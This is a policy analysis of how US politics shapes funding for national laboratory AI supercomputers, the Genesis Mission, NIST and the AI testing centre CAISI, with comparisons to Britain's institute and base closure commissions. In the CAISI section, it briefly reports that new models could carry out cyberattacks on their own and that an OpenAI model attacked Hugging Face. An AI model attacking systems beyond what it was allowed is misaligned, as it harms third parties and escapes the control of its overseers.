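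The harder obstacle to combining the ten machines may be political. A joint run would require every host to clear its machine for the same weeks and turn away local users. A university that had raised its own money for a machine, as NSF requires for its hubs, would have little reason to agree, and legislators from its state might have even less reason to support the plan.

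## AI money at the US national laboratories

The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories already have the buildings, large power supplies and trained staff that most places have to find before they can host a public AI computer. They also have decades of experimental data and staff with security clearances. The members of Congress who represent the labs vote on their funding every year. In fiscal 2026, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee got $2.2 billion from the department, almost five times the total cost of NSF's new facility in Texas.

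### Who owns, runs and pays for the laboratories

The federal government owns the land, buildings and equipment, but contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories. A partnership of the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation, runs Oak Ridge. A company owned by the University of Chicago runs Argonne, outside Chicago, and a subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia in New Mexico. The contractor employs the scientists, and the department pays its costs and a fee. When the department changes contractors, most of the staff stay and work for the new one. A local legislator therefore has much more at stake in the laboratory than in its contractor.

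Ten of the laboratories belong solely to the Department of Energy's Office of Science, the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore get most of their money from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains nuclear warheads. A laboratory's budget combines dozens of separate programme lines, which the department totals in its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026).

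| Laboratory | State | Fiscal 2026, enacted ($ million) | Fiscal 2027, requested ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | New Mexico | 5,125 | 6,754 | +32% |
| Sandia | New Mexico, California | 3,205 | 3,976 | +24% |
| Livermore | California | 2,646 | 3,204 | +21% |
| Oak Ridge | Tennessee | 2,215 | 1,860 | −16% |
| Idaho | Idaho | 1,687 | 1,607 | −5% |
| Berkeley | California | 1,034 | 831 | −20% |
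| Argonne | Illinois | 910 | 754 | −17% |
| Pacific Northwest | Washington | 776 | 619 | −20% |
| Fermilab | Illinois | 725 | 803 | +11% |
| Laboratory of the Rockies | Colorado | 510 | 246 | −52% |
| Seven others | | 2,580 | 2,326 | −10% |
| All 17 | | 21,413 | 22,979 | +7% |

The request would give the three weapons laboratories 27 percent more and the other 14 laboratories 13 percent less. Oak Ridge and Argonne, where the department is putting its new AI supercomputers, would together lose $510 million. But these figures leave out money that the department reuses from earlier years, which is how the president wanted to pay for the AI machines.

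### Seats on the subcommittees

Louisiana receives relatively little Department of Energy money even though its senator John Kennedy chairs the Senate energy and water subcommittee, which suggests that leading such a subcommittee does not bring a state large sums. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification State Tables* (2026) gives these totals for some relevant states.

| State | Leading appropriator in 2026 | Fiscal 2026, enacted ($ million) | Fiscal 2027, requested ($ million) |
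|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | None | 10,118 | 12,373 |
| Tennessee | Chuck Fleischmann, House subcommittee chair | 5,131 | 4,815 |
| Washington | Patty Murray, senior Democrat on the full Senate committee | 4,208 | 3,645 |
| South Carolina | None | 3,786 | 5,072 |
| Ohio | Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrat on the House subcommittee | 759 | 732 |
| Louisiana | John Kennedy, Senate subcommittee chair | 100 | 116 |

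Most of Louisiana's share pays for storing the national oil reserve, and most of Ohio's pays for cleaning up a closed uranium enrichment plant. New Mexico gets almost a fifth of the Energy Department's money because the government put its first weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1943. The wartime bomb project also explains why Tennessee and Washington rank high. Members of Congress from such places tend to seek these seats, so even a strong match between seats and money would be weak evidence that the seats bring in the money.

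Kennedy may want other things from the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), both chambers accepted earmark requests for water projects for fiscal 2027, but neither accepted them for the Department of Energy. The House committee's list includes $160 million for Morganza to the Gulf, a flood protection project in Louisiana. That is more than the Department of Energy spends in the state. Picon (2025) reported in *Senate unveils spending bill that cuts clean energy* that Kennedy held out for deeper cuts when the Senate was writing its fiscal 2026 bill.

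The House committee's fiscal 2027 bill would reverse most of the president's proposed cut to nuclear cleanup at Oak Ridge, which is in Fleischmann's district, but deepen his proposed cut at Hanford, in Washington State. The president asked to cut Oak Ridge cleanup from $602 million to $512 million, and the committee provided $593 million. He asked to cut Hanford cleanup from about $3.2 billion to $2.8 billion, and the committee provided about $50 million less than he requested. It also provided $477 million less than he requested for cleanup as a whole. There may be technical reasons for the difference, such as work at Oak Ridge that was ready to start, but theories of powerful committee chairs predict this kind of result.

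Fleischmann will lose the chair in January 2027, when Democrats take over the House. A new majority usually gives each subcommittee chair to its senior member there, if that person is still in Congress. That would be Kaptur, who held the chair from 2019 to 2022, but the party has to approve the choice. Ohio has no national laboratory, though neighbouring states have sites, so a chair from Ohio would have less local reason to favour one laboratory over another.

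### How much of the Genesis Mission's money is new

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, experimental equipment and data into one platform, and to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. According to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), the order committed no money.

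Congress had already added $265 million in clearly new money for AI through the reconciliation law of July 2025, which passed outside the annual spending bills. The law gave the Department of Energy $150 million for scientific AI models and gave NNSA $115 million to use AI in its own work.

The first awards, made in December 2025, totalled $320 million and went largely to the national laboratories. Zhang found that they funded both new projects and ones the department had already planned, and that the department had opened some of the competitions in 2024. The awards included $30 million to Argonne for a group building AI models and $40 million to four laboratories for a shared cloud service.

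The department then offered about $293 million to teams working on chosen scientific problems. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the science policy think tank IFP, reports that most of the money for these awards and the first ones came from regular appropriations or from funds that laboratories set aside for research they choose. Some came from the reconciliation law, so adding the $265 million to the other two sums would count some money twice.

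In July 2026 the White House announced $5 billion in commitments for AI research. More than 15 agencies were contributing "research awards, funding, datasets, and facilities", according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Datasets and existing facilities may be valuable to researchers, but counting them doesn't increase researchers' budgets.

| Sum | Source | New money for AI? |
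|---|---|---|
| $265 million, 2025 | Reconciliation law | Yes |
| $320 million, December 2025 | Mostly regular appropriations and laboratory funds | Partly |
| $293 million, 2026 | Mostly regular appropriations and laboratory funds | Mostly redirected |
| $1.2 billion, requested for fiscal 2027 | Unspent money for hydrogen projects | Redirected, if Congress agrees |
| $5 billion, July 2026 | Contributions from more than 15 agencies | Unclear, and may overlap with the rest |

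The $1.2 billion would go to a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, mainly to support three supercomputers: Lux at Oak Ridge, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne. The president wanted to take the money from regional hydrogen projects that Congress had funded in the 2021 infrastructure law (Zhang 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). If all $1.2 billion went to Oak Ridge and Argonne, their combined funding would rise by $690 million from fiscal 2026 instead of falling by $510 million.

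The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows the department's AI spending rising from $889 million in fiscal 2026 to $1.97 billion in fiscal 2027. Without this $1.2 billion request, the total would fall to $769 million.

The House committee left the $1.2 billion out of its bill. It would instead transfer $2.675 billion of the unspent infrastructure money to small nuclear reactors. One of the two reactor projects already under way is at Clinch River in Tennessee, where Congress abandoned the breeder reactor in 1983. The committee had other reasons for caution about the AI money. It supported the Genesis Mission but asked for more detail on costs and infrastructure, according to AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists.

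The Department of Energy's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said in April 2026 that the department needed "a lot more" money for the Genesis Mission but found it hard to define how much, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026). Coe planned demonstrations at the White House and in Congress, and said the department really needed to settle funding for later years. So far the mission resembles the rushed starts that Cohen and Noll described.

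### Which research would lose

The president asked for $7.14 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal 2027, 13 percent below the $8.25 billion that Congress enacted for fiscal 2026. Biological and environmental research would lose 54 percent, and the division covering chemistry and materials would lose 20 percent. Particle physics and nuclear physics would each lose about 9 percent. The office's AI funding would stay almost level, at $370 million, so its share of the smaller budget would grow.

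The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows science spending rising by 1 percent. The increase appears only if one adds $1.2 billion for AI and $10 million for a new fusion office to the Office of Science's request, which is a cut by itself. Whether science faces a cut or a small increase depends on whether one counts spending on a supercomputer as a replacement for research grants.

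Congress has seldom accepted deep cuts to the Office of Science. Trump asked for a 17 percent cut for fiscal 2018, and both chambers rejected it in their draft bills (Ambrose 2017, *FY18 Appropriations Bills*). For fiscal 2026 he asked for a 14 percent cut, and Congress gave the office slightly more than the year before. The House committee's fiscal 2027 bill would raise its budget again, to $8.525 billion. The Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents universities, companies and laboratories, asked for $9.5 billion. The office hardly needs a single powerful protector because its funding benefits so many places.

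But the department can also move money within the total that Congress provides, and it seems to have done so in particle physics in fiscal 2026. AI spending there rose from $66 million to $81 million, while the whole particle physics budget grew by less than $11 million. Funding for the rest of the field therefore fell by about $4.5 million.

In nuclear physics, AI spending rose from $20 million to $34 million while the budget for research and operations fell by about $4 million, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative Funding by Congressional Control*. If that budget funded all the AI work, funding for other research and operations fell by about $18 million.

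This could hurt scientists seeking grants more than the totals suggest. Stephenson (2026), in *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report*, told users of Brookhaven's accelerators that research is 23 percent of the nuclear physics budget. That is about $199 million, and the extra $14 million for AI is 7 percent of it. If the $14 million came out of research, and all the research money were in ordinary three-year grants, a third of the grants would end each year. A programme that honours its existing grants would then have to cut those up for renewal by about 21 percent.

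Some of this money stays in physics, although many physicists expected Genesis to squeeze their programmes. The particle and nuclear physics offices sponsor some topics in the Genesis competition, including the use of AI to discover quantum algorithms, according to guidance from Berkeley Lab. A physics group could win back some of the money by proposing AI work. Some of the increase may also be existing work relabelled as AI, since physicists were using machine learning to analyse data long before Genesis.

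Construction has fared better than research, as Cohen and Noll would expect. For fiscal 2027, the president asked to cut the main budget line for particle physics research, which also covers running the machines, by $151 million and to raise construction funding by $36 million. Fermilab would gain money under this request because it is building a large neutrino experiment.

### How the department chose machines, partners and sites

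Outside reviewers had most influence over the research awards. In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications after a merit review, and laboratories lead 87 of them, according to The Quantum Insider's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

The competition's rules helped the laboratories, however. Teams could apply for a first-phase award or a second-phase one, which paid three to five times as much per year and lasted three years. Berkeley Lab told its staff that every second-phase team had to include a national laboratory and a company, while universities were optional. The laboratories were therefore guaranteed a place in every second-phase award before anyone reviewed a proposal. The requirement may be sensible, because the laboratories hold much of the data and equipment, but it makes their share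 of the awards poor evidence that they had the best ideas.

The department chose its newest machines in two different ways. The usual procedure is to invite bids, which takes years. For Discovery, a supercomputer due at Oak Ridge in 2028, the laboratory invited bids in 2024 and later chose Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build it with AMD processors.

The department and the companies announced the partnerships behind Lux, Equinox and Solstice in October 2025. AMD supplies the processors for Lux, and Nvidia supplies them for Equinox and Solstice. Oracle is a partner at both laboratories. The companies invest in the machines and share the computing time with the government. The announcements described a new kind of public-private partnership and did not mention a competition between suppliers or laboratories.

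Speed is a good argument for the partnerships, because AI processors become outdated quickly and the companies promised Lux and Equinox for 2026. But without competing offers, the government can't easily tell whether its share of the computing time is a fair return for the site, electricity and staff. The $1.2 billion request would also use public money to run the machines, upgrade the laboratories' infrastructure and fund quantum research.

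The department also offered federal land to companies that wanted to build private AI data centres. In April 2025 it listed 16 possible sites, and in July it picked the first four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, the Paducah enrichment plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. Companies then had to compete to build there at their own expense.

All four selected sites are in states that Trump won in 2024, although about half of the 16 candidates were in states that Kamala Harris won. Idaho and Oak Ridge also had strong representation on the House Appropriations Committee, from Mike Simpson and Fleischmann. This is more suspicious than anything in the choice of supercomputers. However, the four are very large nuclear sites with spare land, while several of the candidates in Democratic states are compact suburban laboratories. Ohio's old enrichment plant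 would be a useful comparison, because it resembles Paducah and is in a state Trump won, but was not among the first four.

### Attempts to close or merge laboratories

The most serious attempt to shrink the national laboratory system came after the Cold War. In 1995 a panel led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, recommended moving most of Livermore's nuclear weapons work to Los Alamos over several years. That September, President Clinton decided to keep all three weapons laboratories.

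Clinton's stated reason was that the United States was about to give up nuclear test explosions and needed independent laboratories to check each other's judgements about ageing warheads. This was a serious argument, since scientists at one laboratory may miss their own mistakes. But Livermore is in California, which had 54 electoral votes, and Clinton was standing for re-election the next year. Both reasons favoured the same decision, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

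In the same year, House Republicans proposed a bill to abolish the department and have a commission decide which laboratories to close, but it failed. In 2011 the department's inspector general suggested a similar commission, modelled on the one for military bases. Congress later set up a commission to review the laboratories, but the commission's 2015 report was mainly about managing them better.

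Presidents have more success when they leave the laboratory itself open. Brookhaven, on Long Island, stopped running its main nuclear physics collider in fiscal 2026, but it is getting a new one, which protects many of the jobs. In 2026 the Department of Energy also began merging its particle and nuclear physics offices. The merger unsettled physicists but closed no laboratory, so few legislators had a local reason to stop it.

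Cuts without a replacement meet more resistance. The president asked in fiscal 2026 and again in fiscal 2027 to close a network of stations that measure clouds and sunlight for climate research. Congress refused the first time, and for fiscal 2027 the House committee proposed giving the programme that includes the stations about $281 million more than the president requested. The new majority is likely to be at least as protective. *A New Top Priority for House Democrats?* (Curwood and Doering, 2026) reports that climate science is among the issues Democrats plan to take up on the House Science Committee in January.

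### Capability or protection

The supercomputers' locations fit the laboratories' abilities well. In November 2025 the three fastest supercomputers in the world were at Livermore, Oak Ridge and Argonne, according to the House Science Committee. Livermore's is used for weapons work, so Oak Ridge and Argonne are the obvious hosts for open research. The biggest of the three new AI machines is going to Argonne, in a state that voted against Trump and had neither subcommittee chair. Berkeley, which runs another of the department's main computing centres, is getting a large Nvidia machine, Doudna, although California is not much of a political ally either.

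The House committee's treatment of the $1.2 billion also counts against the simple view that committee chairs protect favoured laboratories. A chair determined to win AI money for Oak Ridge would have tried to keep it. Fleischmann's committee instead proposed $59 million more than in fiscal 2026 for the Office of Science's regular computing programme, which supports machines at several laboratories. That choice could still serve Oak Ridge, because Congress tends to renew regular funding, which may make it worth more to a laboratory than a single transfer.

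But the laboratories' abilities partly result from earlier politics. Oak Ridge won a competition to host a leading civilian supercomputer in 2004, seven years before Fleischmann entered Congress. His predecessor, Zach Wamp, was also on the energy and water subcommittee. If Wamp helped Oak Ridge get the buildings and power lines that later made it the best site, then it would have been chosen for Lux on merit that it owed to politics. Like the Shuttle's contractors, an established laboratory can win later work without new political favours.

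Researchers could measure the influence of protectors by comparing laboratory funding under different House chairs. Simpson, from Idaho, held the post until the end of 2018, followed by Kaptur and then Fleischmann. For each year, researchers could subtract the president's request for each laboratory from the amount the House committee proposed. If chairs matter, Idaho should have done unusually well under Simpson, and Oak Ridge under Fleischmann, compared with similar laboratories in the same years. The committee's figures are better for this than final budgets, which also reflect the Senate's wishes. The chair will change again in January 2027, this time with the same president in office.

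Such a test would still miss favours that the department does for a chair without being asked. Finding those would require the department's records. The most useful would be any comparison it made of other laboratories as sites for Lux, Equinox and Solstice, including how soon each could have supplied power, what upgrades it needed and what the computing would have cost. For the 278 research awards, reviewers' scores would show whether laboratory-led teams won with weaker proposals than the universities that lost.

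## What decides the budgets of AI safety institutes

CAISI, the federal office that tests advanced AI systems, provides very few local jobs for members of Congress to defend, so in theory its budget depends on how much the president and legislators value its national benefit. In fiscal 2026, it received less than half a percent of what Oak Ridge National Laboratory got from the Department of Energy. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is a good place to test the theory because it also runs a programme with centres in every state and passes earmarked money to outside recipients.

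### NIST's budget with and without earmarks

NIST's total budget rose by 60 percent from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2026, but its laboratories got less money, according to the agency's own breakdown (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*).

| $ million | Fiscal 2025, enacted | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested | Fiscal 2027, House committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programmes, including CAISI | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
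| Earmarks in the research account | 0.0 | 405.3 | 0.0 | 274.6 |
| Construction earmarks | 0.0 | 257.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Manufacturing USA | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | 175.0 | 175.0 | 0.0 | 175.0 |
| Upkeep of NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |

Earmarks account for $663.2 million of the $690.1 million increase, or 96 percent. NIST's AI work grew by $5 million, less than 1 percent of the increase. However, fiscal 2025 was unusual in having no earmarks. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the stopgap law for that year removed earmark money that the CJS accounts had contained in fiscal 2024. Part of the increase in fiscal 2026 was therefore a return to earlier practice.

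Readers can easily mistake the larger total for a research boom because it includes earmarks. A Senate Appropriations Committee summary described the whole $1.25 billion research account as money for advances in fields such as AI, though a third of it was earmarks. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the new funding as a sign that both parties were "prioritizing American leadership on AI". AIP's *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), a budget tracker, avoids this confusion by leaving earmarks out of most of its charts.

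The earmarks were about 60 times CAISI's $11 million, but NIST could not have moved them to CAISI because Congress had named the recipients and the amounts. NIST mostly passes the money on, and assigns no staff posts to the earmarks in the research account and only four to the construction earmarks, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

Congress could have allocated the money differently when it wrote the Commerce, Justice, Science bill. But a member who gave up funding for a laboratory at a local college would have had no assurance that the money would go to AI testing rather than something else in the bill.

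Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy, lists fiscal 2026 projects that include a bioprocessing equipment centre at Kansas State University, a biomedical research centre at Hood College and a design hub at the Maryland Institute College of Art. None of the projects it lists is an AI centre. Jerry Moran of Kansas chairs the Senate CJS subcommittee, and its senior Democrat, Chris Van Hollen, represents Maryland, where the other two colleges are. This fits the theory that committee members get more funding for their states, but a few examples out of more than 239 projects can't establish it.

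NIST expects to fund one AI centre through Manufacturing USA, a network of manufacturing research institutes. The centre would work on making manufacturing more resilient, not on testing advanced AI.

For fiscal 2027, the House committee proposed slightly less for NIST's laboratories than the president had requested, and $118.5 million less than Congress enacted for fiscal 2026. It also proposed $274.6 million in earmarks, more than twice that cut. The committee was evidently willing to spend more on NIST than the president wanted, as long as the extra money went to earmarks rather than the laboratories.

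### The Manufacturing Extension Partnership

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership supports centres in every state and Puerto Rico that help smaller manufacturers improve their processes. President Trump proposed ending its federal funding for fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027. Congress provided $175 million for fiscal 2026, the same as the year before, and the House committee's bill would keep that amount for fiscal 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican majority listed the programme among the highlights of the fiscal 2026 law.

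MEP's budget is about 16 times CAISI's. Divided equally among the 435 House districts, MEP's budget would come to about $402,000 per district and CAISI's to $25,000.

The House committee accepted the president's cut to the NIST laboratories but rejected the one to MEP. The number of federal jobs does not explain this, since MEP has 89 NIST posts and the laboratory programmes have 2,450, most of them on two campuses in Maryland and Colorado. This is close to a fair test of geographic spread because it compares two parts of one agency in the same bill.

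But MEP also differs from the laboratories in ways unrelated to geography. It dates from the 1980s, its clients know what they would lose, and both parties like to help manufacturers. Congress also protected the laboratories from most of the cut the president proposed for fiscal 2026, so they have defenders too. MEP's support has been enough to keep its budget level but not to raise it, so inflation has been reducing what it can do.

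### How much CAISI has, and how much it might get

Published figures for CAISI's present budget range from $10 million to $55 million, mostly because they cover different things.

Under the joint explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Of that sum, which covers all of NIST's AI work, "up to" $10 million is for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget analysis service. Setting a minimum for AI in general but a maximum for CAISI suggests that the negotiators were not eager to see the centre grow.

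NIST's documents list $11 million for CAISI and $56 million for all AI work, each $1 million more than Congress specified. The extra million for CAISI presumably comes from NIST's other AI money. IFP gives $15 million for CAISI because it adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computing. The loan was spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. NIST's accounts show a $4.3 million transfer for computer modernisation in fiscal 2025, which was probably part of this loan.

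For fiscal 2027, NIST's formal submission requests $27 million for CAISI, while its June presentation lists $28 million. The presentation's figure seems to include the $947,000 inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work. The request is $12 million more than the $15 million that includes the loan, whereas NIST's documents show an increase of $16 million or $17 million.

| Annual sum for CAISI ($ million) | Source | Status in December 2026 |
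|---|---|---|
| 10 | Congress, fiscal 2026 | Enacted, as a maximum |
| 20 | House Science Committee, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Authorization approved by the committee only |
| 26 | IFP, for a limited centre | Outside estimate |
| 27 | President, fiscal 2027 | Requested |
| 84 | IFP, for a fully equipped centre | Outside estimate |
| 100 | Representative Jay Obernolte's amendment | Offered and withdrawn |

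The request would pay for 34 new jobs. NIST would spend $11 million of the increase on rapid tests of new American and foreign models, and $5 million on research and published evaluations. With the money, it expects to publish eight evaluation reports in fiscal 2027 instead of four.

Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the $20 million in his bill "insufficient" but withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. In July he told the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios agreed that it could use more money. The Science Committee's chairman, Babin, also supported a higher sum, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment. None of this provides funding, and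 the bill's $20 million is less than the president requested.

IFP based its $84 million estimate on interviews with AI evaluation organisations and on staffing at similar bodies. It assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. The four main kinds of work come to $52 million, enough for about 150 people, and management, contractors and computing make up the rest. IFP has lobbied for more CAISI funding, but it publishes the assumptions behind its estimate. Under IFP's limited version, which the president's request would roughly pay for, CAISI would have $26 million to run basic tests and would leave out many secondary tasks.

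The appropriations committees' positions are less clear. NIST's June table gives the House committee's total for the laboratories but no separate figure for CAISI. Because that total is less than the president requested, giving CAISI its full increase would mean cutting other laboratory work slightly more than he proposed. His budget would already cut quantum research by $29.5 million and basic measurement research by $52.9 million from their inflation-adjusted levels.

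The Senate Appropriations Committee's November draft provides $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, and its summary doesn't mention CAISI. That amount is a little below the fiscal 2026 level of $1.18 billion if it excludes earmarks, but NIST's laboratories could lose much more if it includes them.

Until Congress passes a full-year bill, CAISI stays at about its fiscal 2026 rate, though NIST could move money to it internally. IFP puts the research account at about $1.1 billion and estimates that about 70 percent of it is flexible, but only $843.9 million of the account is for NIST's own laboratories. An extra $16 million for CAISI would be about 2 percent of the laboratories' amount. The main obstacle would be the explanatory statement, which limits CAISI's funding with the words "up to". NIST would have to justify exceeding that limit to the committees that set it.

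### Is CAISI small because it has few jobs in few districts?

The difference between the president's request and Congress's decisions supports the local-jobs explanation. The president proposed more for CAISI and nothing for earmarks or MEP. In fiscal 2026, Congress restored the programmes with recipients across the country. It has given CAISI $10 million in each of three years.

But Congress made only one or two decisions in setting those three identical figures. The government created the centre in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, and its first $10 million came in fiscal 2024, when Congress cut NIST's budget by more than 10 percent. Public Knowledge (2025), an advocacy group, notes that a stopgap law then extended that funding through fiscal 2025. NIST had asked for $47.7 million more for its research account that year, but Congress never passed a regular appropriations bill. Appropriators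 could not fully reconsider the centre's funding until fiscal 2026. The centre's newness and stopgap funding can therefore explain much of the flat budget.

CAISI has also had trouble hiring, which weakens the case for a fast budget increase. Kratsios told Congress that people with the necessary skills can easily earn more at companies. NIST's request lists its senior research posts at $143,913 or $169,279 a year, while IFP assumed $195,200. In fiscal 2025, NIST had 81 posts across all its AI work but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff, and it committed only $38.2 million of the $51 million that Congress had provided. A federal hiring freeze probably caused some of this, but an appropriator who saw unspent money would still have an ordinary reason not to add more.

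Disputes over AI regulation seem to have affected the centre's purpose more than its budget. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name and shifted its work towards national security and foreign models. Its appropriation stayed at $10 million despite partisan hostility to the original institute, and the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill unanimously. These disputes could still delay funding, because Obernolte and Lori Trahan's wider draft bill combines CAISI provisions with limits on state AI laws.

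Companies show little sign of keeping the budget down. The software company Workday and two technology trade groups signed ARI's April letter asking House appropriators for more NIST and CAISI funding (ARI, 2026). Companies may prefer voluntary testing by a federal centre to compulsory testing in many states. But none of the largest AI developers signed the letter, and they could be lobbying differently in private.

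The Bureau of Industry and Security is the best counterexample to the local-jobs explanation. It enforces export controls, including those on advanced chips, and creates few jobs in most districts. It is in the same spending bill as CAISI. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal 2026, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) proposes $414.2 million for fiscal 2027, a 76 percent increase. Senators will evidently raise an office's budget even if it creates few local jobs, when they think its work is important enough.

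Interest in CAISI has grown since its budget request, even though its local jobs have not changed. According to IFP, the administration wrote the request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. In July Obernolte cited OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If Congress now provides $27 million or more without moving any of the work, a lack of local jobs cannot have been the main obstacle. That lack probably explains why few legislators fought for CAISI earlier, but CAISI's newness and trouble hiring seem to have affected the size of its budget at least as much.

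### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its money comes from the department's budget, which the Treasury sets in spending reviews that usually cover several years. Parliament votes on the totals, but only ministers can propose spending, so a backbencher cannot add a local project in return for support.

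The Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade group, says in a letter published by the Office of Senator Young that the British institute has ten times CAISI's staff and funding. That implies a British budget of about $100 million. IFP calculates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share of government spending. Because the US federal government spends roughly four times as much as the British government, IFP's figure implies a British budget of more than $200 million. The difference may be that IFP counts computing or research grants that the trade group leaves out. On either figure, Britain spends several times as much as the United States does on CAISI.

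Most of the British institute's staff work in London, so it provides as few jobs in most MPs' constituencies as CAISI does in most congressional districts. The local-jobs theory can still explain why the institute is better funded, because British ministers don't need to offer members local benefits to win their votes for each spending item.

The American request counts against that explanation. The president doesn't need local jobs to justify requesting money, yet he asked for only $27 million, about a quarter of the lower British figure. Most of the gap therefore existed before Congress decided anything for fiscal 2027. The White House also requested nothing for MEP, so it wasn't tailoring the budget to please Congress. The request was therefore probably not small because the White House expected Congress to refuse more.

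A simpler explanation is that the British government made AI safety a national priority in 2023 and the American government did not. The comparison also understates American spending, because the energy laboratories and security agencies do some AI testing too. IFP expects CAISI to rely partly on the departments of Energy and Homeland Security for tests involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

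### Spreading testing centres over many states

MEP's survival suggests that people who want more AI testing could press Congress to set up testing centres in ten or more states, so that many legislators would have one to defend. CAISI's supporters have so far argued mainly from national security, competition with China and the need for standards. If those arguments stop persuading legislators, as might happen when AI is less prominent in the news, a network of centres would be harder to cut than a single office.

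There are practical arguments for it too. CAISI could recruit people who don't want to move to the Washington area. A centre near a large hospital system or a farming region could test AI products in the places that use them, and universities could supply students and part-time experts.

The extra sites would have to bring in enough money to cover their own costs. If each centre needs $3 million a year for secure rooms, managers and administration, and each technical employee costs $350,000, as IFP assumes, then IFP's $84 million could employ about 231 technical staff at one centre but only 154 across ten. Employing 231 across ten centres would take $111 million, so the extra sites would have to attract at least $27 million more from Congress. If they made the programme as popular as MEP, with a budget of $175 million a year, the ten centres could employ more than 400 technical staff.

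That calculation assumes 400 suitable people would take the jobs. Only two of the 34 posts in the president's request are for senior specialists in offensive cybersecurity. If the new staff were spread over ten centres, each centre would get three or four, and at least eight centres would get no such specialist. Small teams would also struggle to test a new model before the next one replaced it.

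Security is a stronger objection. Testers may handle unreleased models, methods for attacking computer networks and classified information about weapons. Each additional site needs cleared staff and protected computers, and gives spies and thieves another target. Companies that provide models by agreement might share less with ten centres than with one.

The purpose of the work could also change. A legislator who defends a local centre will want results that local voters and employers can see, such as help for small firms adopting AI. Such help may be useful, but MEP already provides something similar, and it would do little to show whether a new model can help someone make a weapon. A centre that depends on local companies for political support may also hesitate to publish bad news about their products. Once ten states have centres, closing a weak one would mean overcoming opposition from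 its state's senators.

The drawbacks would be smaller if Congress spread only the parts of the work that don't need secrecy. CAISI could keep its tests of unreleased models in one place and pay universities in many states to develop measurement methods, with outside reviewers choosing the projects. Tests that need cleared staff could go to energy laboratories that already employ them. The U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), an AI standards bill that Senator Todd Young and three colleagues introduced in February, moves slightly in this direction. According to the trade group's letter, it would create AI testbeds and promote cooperation among the federal science agencies.

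Supporters could also leave CAISI as it is and win votes for it by funding projects elsewhere in the bill, as in Evans's account of vote-buying. That would protect its testing from local pressure. But it requires someone who both controls projects and cares about CAISI, and Obernolte's committee does not write spending bills. Congress put $663.2 million of earmarks into NIST's fiscal 2026 budget, and CAISI still got no more than the year before.

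## Rules and contracts that limit pork-barrel spending

Congress caps earmarks across federal spending as a whole, not by agency, so the caps did not stop NIST's budget from including $663.2 million in earmarks. Most rules and contracts meant to limit pork-barrel spending have similar gaps. They block one way to steer money, such as choosing a site, but leave legislators, contractors or the president free to use another.

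### Base closure commissions

When the government closes a military base, one district loses the jobs while taxpayers everywhere share the savings. The local member of Congress therefore fights hard against the closure, and hardly anyone pushes for it. Arnold's 1979 study found that members of the military committees protected their bases better than other members did between 1952 and 1974. In 1977 Congress required long studies before any large closure, and opponents could challenge those studies in court. Large closures then practically stopped (Tilghman 2025, *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*).

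Congress broke the deadlock over closing military bases by giving temporary powers to an independent commission in 1988, and again in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. In the later rounds, the government published its criteria first. The secretary of defense applied them and sent a list of bases to the commission, while GAO reviewed the department's work. The commission held public hearings and could change the list where the secretary had departed substantially from the criteria. The president then had to accept or return the whole list. Once he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution within 45 days rejecting all of them.

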